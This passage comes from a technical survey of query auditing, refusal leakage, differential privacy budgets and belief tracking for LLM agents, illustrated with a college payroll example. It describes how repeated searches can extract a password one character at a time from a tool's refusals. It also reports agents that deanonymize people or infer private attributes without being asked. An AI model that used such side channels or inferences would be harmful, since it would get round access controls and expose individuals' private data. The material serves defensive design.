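The auditor refuses because of the first line. An auditor that looked at the true answer would refuse only if neither man earned 22, so its refusal would reveal Flynn's salary. The simulatable auditor would refuse no matter what the men earned.

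The auditor doesn't refuse every follow-up, though. Suppose the agent learns that the highest salary among all eight professors is 25, then asks for the highest among the four women. The candidate answers are 24, 25 and 26. If the answer is 24, any of the four men could earn 25 and any of the four women could earn 24. If it is 25, even more people could have the top salary, and 26 is impossible. No possible answer would reveal anyone's exact salary, so the auditor answers.

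### Allowing a small risk

The same approach fails for data with known limits. Any count of yes-or-no values might be zero, which would reveal that everyone in the group has a no. An auditor that had to rule out every possible disclosure would therefore refuse every count, even one over ten thousand people. Kenthapadi and colleagues avoid this by defining compromise in terms of probability. Their definition allows disclosures that are sufficiently unlikely and also covers partial compromise.

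The auditor and the questioner start with the same probability distribution for the data. The auditor divides the range of possible values into $\alpha$ equal intervals. For each person $i$ and interval $I$, it compares the probability that the person's value lies in $I$ before and after the answers. The answers are safe if every ratio stays within the limits

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(x_i \in I \mid \text{answers})}{\Pr(x_i \in I)} \;\le\; 1+\lambda$$

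The smaller $\lambda$ is, the less the questioner can learn. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because ruling out an interval also counts as a compromise.

To test an auditor, Kenthapadi and colleagues use a game with up to $T$ rounds. In each round, the questioner chooses a query, possibly based on earlier replies, and the auditor answers truthfully or refuses. The questioner wins if any ratio goes outside the limits in any round. The auditor meets the definition if no strategy lets the questioner win with probability greater than $\delta$.

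For example, suppose salaries are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 30, in thousands of dollars. With six equal intervals and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability that a salary falls in a given interval starts at 16.7% and must stay between 11.1% and 25%. If two people earn 50 together, each must earn at least 20, so the probability that a given one of them earns less than 20 falls to zero and the probability of more than 25 rises to 50%. But if they earn exactly 30 together, each could still earn anything from 0 to 30 with equal probability, so the questioner has learned nothing about either salary taken alone. The probabilities stay within the limits only if the total is within about 1.9 of 30, which happens for just 12% of possible pairs, so an auditor that can't look at the true total should refuse.

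Kenthapadi and colleagues' auditor for totals estimates this risk by sampling. When a new query arrives, it does the following.

1. It draws a random database that fits all the earlier answers.
2. It calculates what the answer to the new query would be in that database.
3. It draws many more databases that fit this invented answer as well, and uses them to estimate the new probability of each interval for each person.
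4. It notes whether any ratio is outside the limits.

It repeats these steps many times and refuses if the limits fail in too large a share of the trials. Keeping the risk in each round below $\delta/T$ keeps the total risk over $T$ rounds below $\delta$. The threshold for refusing must be slightly below $\delta/T$ to allow for sampling error.

The sampling is feasible in theory because the databases that fit a set of totals form a convex solid with flat sides. A random walk inside such a solid can reach a nearly uniform random point in polynomial time. The auditor avoids the hard counting problems of yes-or-no auditing, but it needs a great many samples for each query.

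Larger groups are much safer. With the same salaries and limits, a total for 200 people would break the limits in fewer than 0.1% of possible databases. If the administrator accepts a 5% risk over 20 queries, each query is allowed a 0.25% risk, so the auditor would answer if this total were the first query.

This guarantee depends on the starting distribution. Salaries at a real college are neither uniform nor independent, and an agent that has read the pay scale for professors starts with better guesses than the auditor assumes. The auditor may then allow an answer that reveals more than its calculation shows.

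### The price in safe queries

A simulatable auditor has to refuse some answers that would do no harm. In the first example, it has to withhold the largest number whenever it has given the total, although the answer is dangerous only if all three numbers are equal. In the statistics department, if the three employees earn different amounts and each is equally likely to earn the most, the auditor always refuses to give the men's maximum, even though it is harmless two times out of three.

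Audit Expert doesn't have this drawback, because the true answers would not help it decide. It can still refuse too often to be useful. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) analysed this risk in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* and found that an auditor of totals on a large database needs to refuse few queries.

A count of the possible groups shows why. Suppose the auditor has stored $r$ rows and the next query covers a random group of the $n$ people, with every group equally likely. The query can reveal person $i$ only if its row is a combination of the stored rows and $e_i$, the row that covers person $i$ alone. At most $2^{r+1}$ of the $2^n$ possible groups meet that condition. Adding up the risk for all $n$ people gives

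$$\Pr(\text{refusal}) \le \frac{n \cdot 2^{r+1}}{2^n}$$

For a payroll of 200 people, the chance of refusal after 150 stored rows is less than one in a trillion. Refusals become common only as $r$ approaches $n$. They eventually become unavoidable, because $n$ independent totals would determine every salary.

Random groups are an easy test because each contains about half the people on the payroll and they overlap in no particular pattern. An office report is more likely to cover a department and then the same department without its professors. In the dean's report on statistics, the second line was already dangerous. Nabar and colleagues' result is therefore good news for broad statistical research, but an agent that breaks small departments down by position may meet refusals almost immediately.

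Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, instead describe an auditor that works out everything a refusal reveals and uses this information, together with the earlier answers, to check each new query. It handles mixtures of totals, maxima, minima and deviations, and treats the auditing as a series of convex optimisation problems, which computers can usually solve efficiently. In the medical leave example, such an auditor would have recorded that Adams and Baker match, so it would detect the danger in the last query.

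An auditor of this kind also has to check what each refusal would reveal before making it, because remembering the refusal afterwards can't undo the disclosure. With the three numbers that add up to 15, it could refuse whenever the largest is 6 or less. A refusal would then show only that each number is between 3 and 6. The auditor could answer in all other cases, where a simulatable auditor would have to refuse. The administrator has to decide whether a range of three units protects the numbers well enough.

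### Permission errors, redactions and locked files

An agent often gets refusals from its permission layer, and these can leak information for the same reason. Suppose the dean's shared folder has a file of notes on each of twelve employees, and the permission layer blocks any file in which a scanner finds medical details. While looking for a change in somebody's working hours, the office agent opens eleven of the files but gets a permission error on Baker's. The error reveals that Baker's file contains medical details, though the agent has read none of them.

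A redaction mark can reveal more, because the surrounding text stays in place. If a note gives the dates of Baker's absence and a mark labelled "health" covers the reason, the agent learns when Baker was away and roughly why. A locked file can disclose something before the agent tries to open it. If the title in the folder listing mentions a disciplinary hearing and Hayes's name, the agent learns that there was a hearing, though the lock protects the details.

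*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* deals with a similar rule for single facts about a person. The rule rejects a query if the answer would make the questioner more than 15% sure of the true value. Suppose the questioner knows only that someone is between 21 and 40, with each age equally likely, and asks whether the person is between 25 and 29. A "yes" would leave five ages at 20% each, while a "no" would leave fifteen at about 7% each. If the rule is applied only to the person's true age, the query is rejected only when the answer is yes, so a rejection reveals that the person is between 25 and 29. The solution is to check every age the person might have and reject the query if the answer for any of them would break the limit.

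A permission rule for an agent is simulatable if the task, the agent's requests and the results it has already received are enough to predict the decision.

| Rule | What decides | Simulatable? |
|---|---|---|
| No personnel files during budget tasks | The task and the file's location | Yes |
| No more than 20 files in one task | The agent's earlier requests | Yes |
| No outgoing email after the agent reads a medical record | What the agent has already received | Yes |
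| No payroll total that would fix a salary under Audit Expert's test | The queries so far | Yes |
| No files in which a scanner finds medical details | Content the agent hasn't seen | No |
| Black out the names of people under investigation | Content the agent hasn't seen | No |

A developer can test a rule by replacing the protected content with different content that fits everything the agent has seen. If the permission layer then makes a different decision on the same request, the rule is not simulatable.

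A rule that blocks files labeled confidential can still leak a secret if the labels depend on what the files contain. Suppose an administrator reads all twelve files in advance and marks Baker's as confidential. An agent that can see the labels could predict the refusal, but the label reveals the same information the refusal would have. The leak disappears only if the administrator labels files by a criterion unrelated to the individual's secret, such as marking every employee's notes as confidential.

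The scanner's rule can be made simulatable in the same way. If any notes file might contain medical details, the permission layer refuses all twelve. The agent then can't learn anything about Baker from the refusal, but it also can't find the change in working hours. Allowing all twelve is simulatable too, but it gives the agent Baker's full medical details.

For documents, then, a refusal that leaks some information is sometimes the better option. How much it leaks depends on the secret. If the protected fact is whether Baker has had medical treatment at all, the refusal may disclose nearly everything. If the scanner blocks the payroll system's setup note because it contains a password, the refusal reveals that the note holds something sensitive but not the password itself. Knowing this can still matter if the agent [looks for another way in](#).

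A request is either answered or refused, so each refusal decision reveals at most one bit of information, but an agent that can repeat its requests may collect many bits. Suppose a search tool returns matching lines from any file but blocks results that contain a password. An agent that searches for "password: a", then "password: b" and so on will get empty results until the first character is right, when the tool will refuse. It can then find each remaining character the same way. A password of twelve characters, each from the 94 on a standard keyboard, takes at most 1,128 searches. An agent preparing a budget report has no reason to do this, but one trying to get past a login might.

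The wording of an error can also give the secret away. Explaining a refusal helps an agent choose a permitted route, and it reveals nothing new if the reason is the task or the file's location. But if the reason is something the scanner found, the explanation discloses what the refusal alone would only hint at. Some web services return the same "not found" message for hidden pages as for pages that don't exist, so the error doesn't confirm that a hidden page is there.

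Silently omitting protected records avoids a visible refusal, but it can make the agent's work wrong. If the payroll tool dropped Baker's record, the agent would report a mathematics total of 68 instead of 83. The agent could also notice the omission, because the directory lists four mathematicians and the tool would count three.

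## Noise and budgets as a cap on total learning

The payroll tool could answer a risky query inexactly instead of refusing it. An agent that subtracted one total from another would then get only a rough idea of somebody's salary, and it would have no refusal to draw conclusions from. Deciding how inexact the answers must be is difficult, because an agent can ask many questions and combine the results.

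### Answers from a random sample

Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, proposed a cheap way to blur answers. The tool finds the records that match a query, keeps each one with a fixed probability $p$, and calculates the answer from the records it kept. The questioner still chooses the group but can't control exactly which of its members the answer covers. For a count over $n$ people, the typical relative error is

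$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

If the tool keeps half the records, a count of 100 people is typically off by 10%, and a count of the three employees in the statistics department by 58%.

Trackers work badly against this method. Denning ran 50 tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases, using a tool that kept about 94% of the matching records. The estimates of one person's value were off by 440% to 590% on average. A tracker gets a small number by subtracting large ones, so even slight errors in the large numbers are big compared with the result.

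Asking the same question in different words does more damage. Denning's tool uses the query's wording to choose the sample, so an identical query always gets the same answer. But "men" and "employees who are not women" cover the same people with different samples, and averaging $m$ such answers divides the typical error by $\sqrt{m}$. Finding a count to within one person with 95% confidence takes roughly $15n(1-p)/p$ differently worded queries, or 450 for a group of $n = 30$ when the tool keeps half the records ($p = 0.5$). Denning thought such numbers would deter anyone writing the queries by hand but warned that a computer might generate them. An agent could send that many in one job, since the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* took more than 450 steps.

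The tool can remove this weakness by basing the sample on the matching records instead of the question's wording. A questioner can still split the group. The counts of women by department and by position each add up to the same total, so each breakdown gives a new estimate of that total. An agent that prepares several breakdowns for a report collects these estimates without trying to.

### How little noise is too little

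In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how accurate answers can be before an attacker can rebuild most of the database from them. In their model, each of $n$ people has a yes-or-no secret. The attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have a yes as their secret, and the tool adds some error to each count.

Suppose the attacker asks for the count in every possible group, and every answer is within $E$ of the true count. The attacker then picks any database that fits all the answers to within $E$. This database is wrong about at most $4E$ people. Suppose it had a no for more than $2E$ people whose true value is yes. One of the queries covered exactly those people. Their true count is more than $2E$, so the tool's answer was more than $E$. But their count in the attacker's database is zero, so the database doesn't fit that answer to within $E$. The same argument limits the mistakes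 in the other direction to $2E$.

The college's twelve employees form 4,096 possible groups. If the tool reports how many people in each group are on medical leave, to within one person, an attacker can correctly infer the leave status of at least eight employees, though without knowing which eight are correct.

Nobody can ask about every group in a large database. For a database of $n$ people, Dinur and Nissim's second attack uses only about $n\log^2 n$ random groups and recovers nearly every value if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. In a workforce of 10,000, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so errors well below 1% of the workforce are too small to prevent the attack.

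Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, needed only $n$ queries, and cut the computation from about $n^5$ steps in the worst case to about $n\log n$. Their queries follow a fixed pattern. For four people, one query covers everyone and the other three pair Adams with each colleague in turn. With initials standing for the secrets of Adams, Baker, Cook and Dodd,

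$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(A+B)+(A+C)+(A+D)-(A+B+C+D)\bigr]$$

Similar combinations give the other three values. In a larger database, each person's value is a combination of all $n$ answers, most with only a small weight, so the errors largely cancel. By the reasoning in their proof, if no answer is off by more than $E$, the attacker gets at most $36E^2$ values wrong. With 16,384 people and errors of up to 5, that is at most 900 wrong values, or at least 94% right.

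Dwork and Yekhanin also gave an attack on one chosen person that works even when nearly half of the answers are wildly wrong, as long as the rest are very accurate. The number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the database, but the queries must count some people several times, which an ordinary payroll tool wouldn't allow.

Reconstruction attacks are practical. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) report in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that the US Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for 2020 census data. They also note that stopping reconstruction isn't enough to protect privacy. A tool that answers every query from one fixed random half of the database prevents an attacker from recovering three quarters of the secrets, but it may reveal everything about the people in that half.

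### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the answers. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two databases that are identical except that one has an extra record, and let $M$ be a method of answering that includes some randomness. As Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, explains, $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if for every such pair and every set $T$ of possible answers,

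$$\Pr[M(x) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in T]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding Dodd's record to the database makes any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

The standard way to achieve this for a number is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise $z$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-|z|/s}$, where the scale $s$ is also the average size of the error. If one record can change the true answer by at most $\Delta$, the tool sets

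$$s = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Adding or removing a record then shifts the centre of the noise by at most $\Delta$, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/s} = e^{\varepsilon}$.

One person changes a count by at most 1, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the average error in a count is 10. The top salary on the college's pay scale is 25, in thousands of dollars, so one person can change a salary total by up to 25 and the average error is 250, which is more than the college's whole payroll of 194. For 10,000 people with the same average salary, the payroll would be about 162,000 and the same noise would be an error of about 0.15%. Differential privacy would therefore make the dean's report useless but would hardly affect the same report for a very large university.

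The guaranteed limit on what the noisy answers reveal about Dodd's record stays the same whatever the agent does with them, including storing them, comparing them, or combining them with the staff directory. Unlike Audit Expert, this guarantee doesn't require an administrator to guess what the agent already knows.

Differential privacy still allows some inferences about a person. In Vadhan's example, someone learns from a study that smoking is linked to lung cancer, and concludes that a smoker they know is at greater risk. The study would have supported this conclusion even if that smoker hadn't taken part, so the inference doesn't count as a loss of privacy. Similarly, if the agent learns that professors at a large university earn about 20 on average, it has a fair idea of what any particular professor earns.

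### Fifty answers at 0.1 each

Privacy losses add up. If an agent gets $k$ answers with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each, the total loss is at most $k\varepsilon$. Fifty answers at 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of at most 5, which means they can change the agent's odds on a protected fact by a factor of at most $e^5$, or about 148.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the database contains a particular record. One answer could raise the probability only to about 1.1%, but fifty answers could raise the odds to 148 to 99, or a probability of 60%.

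This is a worst case, in which every answer points as strongly as possible in the same direction. In practice, some answers make the record seem likelier and others make it seem less likely, so they partly cancel. Advanced composition takes advantage of this by allowing a small probability $\delta$ that the loss exceeds the bound. Vadhan's proof shows that the average loss per answer is at most $2\varepsilon^2$. Adding an allowance for chance variation gives

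$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \le 2k\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With fifty answers at 0.1 each and $\delta$ set to one in a million, the first term is 1 and the second is 3.7. Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath later found the tightest possible bound, which is lower.

| Method for fifty answers | Total loss | Largest shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 5 | 148 times |
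| Advanced composition | 4.7 | About 110 times |
| Exact best bound | 3.2 | About 24 times |

The advantage grows when there are many answers with small losses. For 1,000 answers at 0.01 each, simple addition gives 10, or a factor of about 22,000, while the formula above gives 1.9, or a factor of about 6.

A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss across all answers. If losses simply add up, a budget of 1 split evenly across fifty counts allows each a loss of 0.02, which gives an average error of 50 people per count. An agent can't get around the budget by repeating a question and averaging the answers, because each new answer uses part of the budget. The tool can also save its first answer and return it again without using more of the budget.

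Some questions together use less of the budget than the sum of their separate amounts. Each employee belongs to only one department, so adding one record changes only one of the three department totals. The tool can therefore release all three totals using the budget for one.

### Meters and stopping rules

The composition bounds hold even when an agent chooses each query after seeing the last answer, provided the loss for each answer is fixed in advance. But an agent may also choose the accuracy as it goes, for example by taking a rough look at every department and then a more accurate look at the one that seems unusual.

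*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) describes two ways to track privacy loss. A filter halts the analysis before the loss exceeds a preset budget. An odometer shows the loss so far, with no preset limit. The odometer is harder to design because an agent can watch the reading and choose when to stop, so the reading has to be a valid bound on the loss at every moment.

When privacy losses are simply added together, both tools only need to keep a running sum. *DDUO* (2021), a system that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, notes that choosing the losses along the way does not loosen the bounds in this case. Under advanced composition, it makes them slightly looser.

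If the office agent had a budget of 5 and had used 4.8, a filter would refuse a query that would use another 0.3. This refusal depends only on how much the agent has already used, so it is simulatable and reveals nothing about anyone's salary.

Retries should also count against the budget. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes the number of private calls in advance and counts all of them, including failed attempts. In one example, an agent produces four candidate prompts with up to eight attempts each. At 0.025 per attempt, the 32 attempts use at most 0.8 in total. Without such a rule, an agent might notice that its noisy department totals don't add up to the noisy college total and keep asking until they do.

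### Counting leakage in bits

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about individual records, while quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how many bits an output reveals about any secret. The simplest limit comes from counting the possible outputs. A tool that returns one of $N$ options reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however much it read to choose.

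*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, uses this limit. A component without access to private data lists the options, and a component with access replies only with its choice. If the office agent needed to know which of four report layouts the dean preferred, a separate component could read the shared folder and return a number from one to four. The office agent would learn at most two bits about the folder and would never see the payroll system's setup note.

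The average number of bits leaked can be misleading. For example, one faulty tool might always reveal the first eight bits of a random 64-bit key, while another reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. Both leak eight bits on average, but after one use an attacker has a negligible chance of guessing the key with the first tool and about a one in eight chance with the second. Security researchers therefore often measure the chance of guessing the secret in one try. A cap on the number of possible outputs also limits this chance, because an output with $N$ possibilities can multiply the average chance of a correct guess by at most $N$.

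A cap on bits doesn't distinguish useful from protected information. If salaries are whole thousands from 3 to 25, one salary has 23 possible values, or about 4.5 bits. The total for the three employees in the statistics department has 67 possible values, or about 6.1 bits. A general cap strict enough to rule out revealing one salary would therefore also block the department's total. The administrator has to measure the leakage about each salary separately, which brings back the problem of working out what the answers imply.

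Documents make this worse. A random password of twelve keyboard characters contains about 79 bits, while a ten-kilobyte report contains up to 80,000, so an allowance that covers last year's budget report would also cover about a thousand passwords. *L3M* labels different kinds of data, such as "payroll", which would allow separate limits for reports and credentials, but somebody must first notice that the setup note contains a credential.

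*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) caps, in bits, how much each agent in a chain can reveal about its own secret through its output. It then derives a bound on what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The proof assumes that the secrets are independent, so the bound wouldn't carry over directly to a chain of agents that each held one department's payroll, because salaries on a common pay scale aren't independent.

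### Tracking what the agent believes

The age rule described earlier, which rejected any query that could make the questioner too sure of someone's age, is a simple case of belief tracking. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) develops this method for series of queries. A monitor keeps a probability distribution of the questioner's beliefs about a secret. When a query arrives, the monitor calculates how each possible answer would change those beliefs. If any answer would make some value of the secret more probable than a set threshold, the monitor refuses the query. Otherwise it answers and updates the distribution.

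*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a customer's secret date of birth could be any day from 1956 to 1992. A shop asks whether the customer's birthday falls in the next seven days. With a 1% threshold on the probability of any single date, the monitor can answer, because even a yes would leave 259 possible dates. The answer is no. The next day, the shop asks the same question. Only one day is new, so a yes would reveal the exact birthday and leave 37 possible years, at 2.7% each. The monitor refuses, whether or not that day is the customer's birthday.

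Questions that are each safe to answer alone can together reveal too much. In *Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge*, Mardziel (2015) bases the decision to answer on everything the questioner has learned so far, not on how much the latest answer adds. This approach suits agents that run the same job every day and keep their old results.

For the office agent, suppose each salary is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 25, and the threshold is 20%. The agent asks for the statistics department's total. The true answer, 60, would leave no salary more than 12% likely. But a total of 9 would show that all three employees earn 3, so the monitor has to refuse. It could reveal whether the total is above 60, because a yes would raise the probability of the likeliest salary to only 17.6%. That doesn't help an agent that needs the exact total for a budget report.

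Keeping an exact distribution also takes too much computation for large sets of possibilities. Mardziel and colleagues group possibilities into regions and store upper limits on their probabilities. This never underestimates what the questioner knows, but it may overestimate it, so the monitor sometimes refuses a safe query. The method described by Calderón Trilla and colleagues works well for simple calculations with whole numbers, which are very different from an agent reading a folder of documents.

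Like the sampling auditor for totals, the monitor can allow too much if the agent starts out knowing more than the monitor assumes. The same happens if the agent later learns something relevant from a file the monitor doesn't track.

### Exact answers and facts about the system

Noise suits totals and trends because a slightly wrong number can still be useful, but the office agent needs the dean's exact address to email its report. Likewise, a file path with one wrong character fails, and a command with a random change may do something harmful. Differential privacy is the wrong tool for such requests. If the address were the protected record, the tool would have to give nearly the same answer whatever the address was. Vadhan similarly notes that a differentially private analysis can't pick out a particular patient for a drug trial.

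Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the system as a whole. The payroll database's column names and the nightly backup time stay the same when one employee's record is removed, so revealing them uses none of the privacy budget. Even a fact that appears in the records gets little protection if it affects many of them, because the guarantee for a group of $k$ people weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pay freeze that affects 10,000 employees would have a $k\varepsilon$ of 1,000, which is no practical protection.

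Belief tracking can cover facts about a system if someone lists them as secrets. If the backup were equally likely to start at any hour and the threshold were 10%, the monitor could tell the agent whether it starts between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., because either answer leaves twelve possible hours. It would refuse to say whether the backup starts between 6 p.m. and midnight, because a yes would leave only six. But nobody can list every fact an agent might come across in a shared folder.

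### Budgets in current agents

Some recent work uses budgets to keep outsiders from learning data that an agent already has. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), for example, an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano holds a patient's private values and answers an adversary's questions through tools that add noise. Limiting what the agent itself learns requires applying the protection before a tool result reaches the model.

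*PlanTwin* (2026) sets a budget for how much the system may disclose in total about each object in the local environment to a planning model that runs in the cloud. The planner receives an abstract description of the environment instead of the raw content. In one test, the budgets stayed in force across 58 tasks. The planner used up the budgets in all ten fields of work, and the system excluded eight objects that had exceeded theirs. The average planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767.

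That small average drop is encouraging, but scores changed more on some kinds of task. They rose by 0.133 on document tasks and 0.185 on security tasks, so they must have fallen on others. The gains came partly from useful context the planner kept from earlier tasks, which is itself a form of incidental knowledge. A used-up allowance also shows only that disclosure reached the permitted maximum, so the protection depends on setting that maximum low enough.

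Lahjouji and Colaco suggest setting the required accuracy first, then allowing only the smallest privacy loss that achieves it. For a university-wide payroll total, the dean might accept an error of 1%, and the tool could then add much more noise than a fixed loss of 0.1 would require. They also stress that the budget has to cover an agent's whole session, not each query separately. They found no framework that combines a privacy budget, access decisions and protections on document searches into one guarantee for a whole run. Without one, a carefully budgeted payroll tool offers little protection if the agent can also open a spreadsheet of last year's salaries.

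## What an auditor for an agent would have to do

An auditor for the office agent would have to track everything the agent reads, because a single inference may combine payroll totals, an old spreadsheet, the agent's own notes and another agent's message.

### From a list of secrets to a decision

Before the agent starts, someone has to list the protected facts. For the college, these might be every employee's salary, medical history and disciplinary record. The auditor also needs a list of what the agent already knows, such as the published pay scale and anything in its notes from earlier jobs.

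While the agent works, the auditor logs everything the tools return, including folder listings, file properties and error messages. It keeps each entry even after the text has left the agent's context, because the agent may have copied that text into a note.

The auditor holds back each new result until it has worked out what the agent could deduce from it. Let $S$ be the list of protected facts, $K$ what the agent knew at the start, and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ the logged results, including the one being held. The protected facts that the agent could deduce are

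$$D_t = \{\,s \in S : K \cup \{o_1, \dots, o_t\} \vdash s\,\}$$

where $\vdash$ again means "supports". For salary totals, the row-space test does this calculation. Documents need a different method.

Next, the auditor compares these facts with the minimum scope, $M$, for the route the agent is taking. Some of them may follow from $K$ and $M$ alone, so even an agent that collected nothing extra could deduce them. The others are avoidable:

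$$D_t \setminus \{\,s \in S : K \cup M \vdash s\,\}$$

If the task doesn't need the new result, the auditor can refuse it and the agent can still finish. There is some reason to refuse even when the result reveals nothing yet. An unnecessary total that is harmless now may expose a salary when combined with a necessary one later, and the auditor can't take back a total the agent has already seen.

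If the task does need the result, the auditor can make it less precise or ask a person to decide. It would have to treat incoming information the way *ToolMinimize* treats the information an agent sends out. In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near a cancer hospital, and the software replaces the hospital's address with "New York, NY" before the weather service receives it. The software can also block a call or ask the user to confirm it.

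### A run in the dean's office

Suppose the dean wants each department's salary total and the total for female professors. The agent opens the staff directory, and the auditor logs it. The auditor can tell from the directory which people each payroll query covers, and that Dodd is the only female computer science professor.

The payroll tool returns salary totals of 51, 83 and 60 for the departments and 87 for the four female professors. These totals don't reveal anyone's salary. The agent then sees that last year's report had a line for female professors in mathematics and statistics, so it requests that total too. The query covers three people, which is enough for the payroll tool to answer. The auditor holds back the answer and compares the last two queries.

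| Query | Cook | Dodd | Flynn | Knapp | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female professors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 87 |
| Female professors in mathematics and statistics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Held |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves only Dodd, so the auditor flags her salary. The held answer is 72, and releasing it would reveal that her salary is $87 - 72 = 15$. Every call complied with the payroll tool's rules. The auditor can find the problem without looking at the 72, so refusing to release it would reveal nothing about Dodd's pay.

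If the dean doesn't need the extra line, the auditor can refuse it and the agent can still complete the report. If the dean does need it, the auditor might round the total to the nearest ten, but this isn't always safe. The pay scale stops at 25, so the three women can earn at most 75 together. If they earned 75, the rounded answer would be 80. No other possible total rounds to 80, so the agent would know that Dodd earns $87 - 75 = 12$.

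Saying only whether the total is above 68 would be safer. If salaries are whole thousands, a yes means that Dodd earns between 12 and 18, and a no means that she earns between 19 and 25. The true answer is yes. The college would have to decide whether seven possible salaries are enough protection, and whether such a vague line is useful in a budget report.

The auditor could instead ask the dean, who may be entitled to see individual salaries anyway. It should ask directly, because an explanation sent through the agent would show the agent the subtraction.

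### The closest published systems

No published system appears to do all of this for language-model agents. The closest is the database gateway in *FactGate* (Wu, 2026), which stands between an agent and a frozen copy of a company's reporting data. A person approves a task and limits how many different values the agent may receive, how many stored values may go into producing them, and how many different query conditions and results it may use. The gateway holds each answer until it has counted the new items and checked the limits. Subtasks that the agent hands to other agents count towards the same limits.

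In one test, Wu ran a fixed series of 100 queries. Ordinary row-level permissions allowed them all. With limits set at about 70% of what the whole series would use, the gateway answered the first 36 queries, refused the 37th, and released nothing after that.

The gateway doesn't calculate what the answers imply. Wu says it measures a quantity defined by the task's contract, "not the agent's knowledge". The first of the two totals for female professors draws on four salaries, and the gateway counts all four. The second draws on three of the same salaries, so the gateway adds none to the count, although this answer exposes Dodd's pay.

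Counting also gives limited protection against a series of yes-or-no questions. Under the default limits, an agent can find a 64-bit number with 64 queries that each halve the remaining possibilities. Refusals can leak information too, and Wu states that the gateway is not a simulatable auditor.

It accepted 22 of 40 test queries that a language model wrote, and took 22 to 144 times as long as the database alone to answer new queries. Still, it already logs every query and holds back every result, so a developer could add the row-space test for totals.

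Other systems track an agent's history without working out what it implies. *AIRGuard* (2026) continuously records an agent's actions and checks them for risky sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. Two requests for salary totals would not match such a sequence. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where labelled data can go. According to their survey, it is the only protection that covers both inference from combined sources and inference across sessions. It could stop the agent from emailing anything derived from payroll data, but the agent would still have both totals.

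### Records outside the database

The row-space test assumes that the auditor's equations include everything relevant. *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, calls this the closed-world assumption. The report lists eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences. Seven are in the database, including its structure, its statistics, and the presence or absence of a record. The other four are outside it, including specialist knowledge and common sense, and the report warns that real adversaries will use them.

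Suppose the agent learns that the two computer science professors earn a total of 35. The shared folder also contains an old grant application that gives Adams's salary as 20, so Dodd must earn 15. To catch this, the auditor has to find the salary in the grant application and add it to the matrix as another row.

An agent with web access can draw on far more. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents anonymised records and a second source that overlapped with them. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even when the task was ordinary analysis and nobody asked it to identify anyone. The researchers also asked a Gemini agent to search the open web for the people behind 40 anonymous search histories from the set that AOL released in 2006, and could confirm ten of the identities it proposed. *Large-scale online deanonymization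 with LLMs* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify a person from a summary of their anonymous online profile without special software.

The auditor can log the web pages an agent opens, but it can't predict what the agent will find next. On Monday it may release an anonymised table because nothing in the log identifies anyone in it. If the agent opens a public staff page on Tuesday, the auditor has to recognise that this ordinary page, combined with the table, now identifies someone.

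### Text instead of totals

An auditor can use algebra to work out what follows from a salary total, which has only one meaning, but a remark in an email might suggest several things, some more strongly than others.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed how much language models can infer from ordinary writing. In its best-known example, someone complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles, worked out details such as age, income and place of birth by hand, and gave the comments to nine models. The models' first guesses were correct up to about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Removing personal details with anonymisation software didn't prevent the inferences, because the models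 also used dialect and other indirect clues.

Newer models can reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* tested assistants whose memory contained evidence of a private attribute, such as diabetes or pregnancy, on routine messages about travel or meals. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but in 25.2% of cases another model could infer it from at least one of five replies. A reply might request a low-salt meal or a fridge for medicine, for example. To correct for lucky guesses, the figure already subtracts how often the second model named the attribute when the assistant had no evidence of it.

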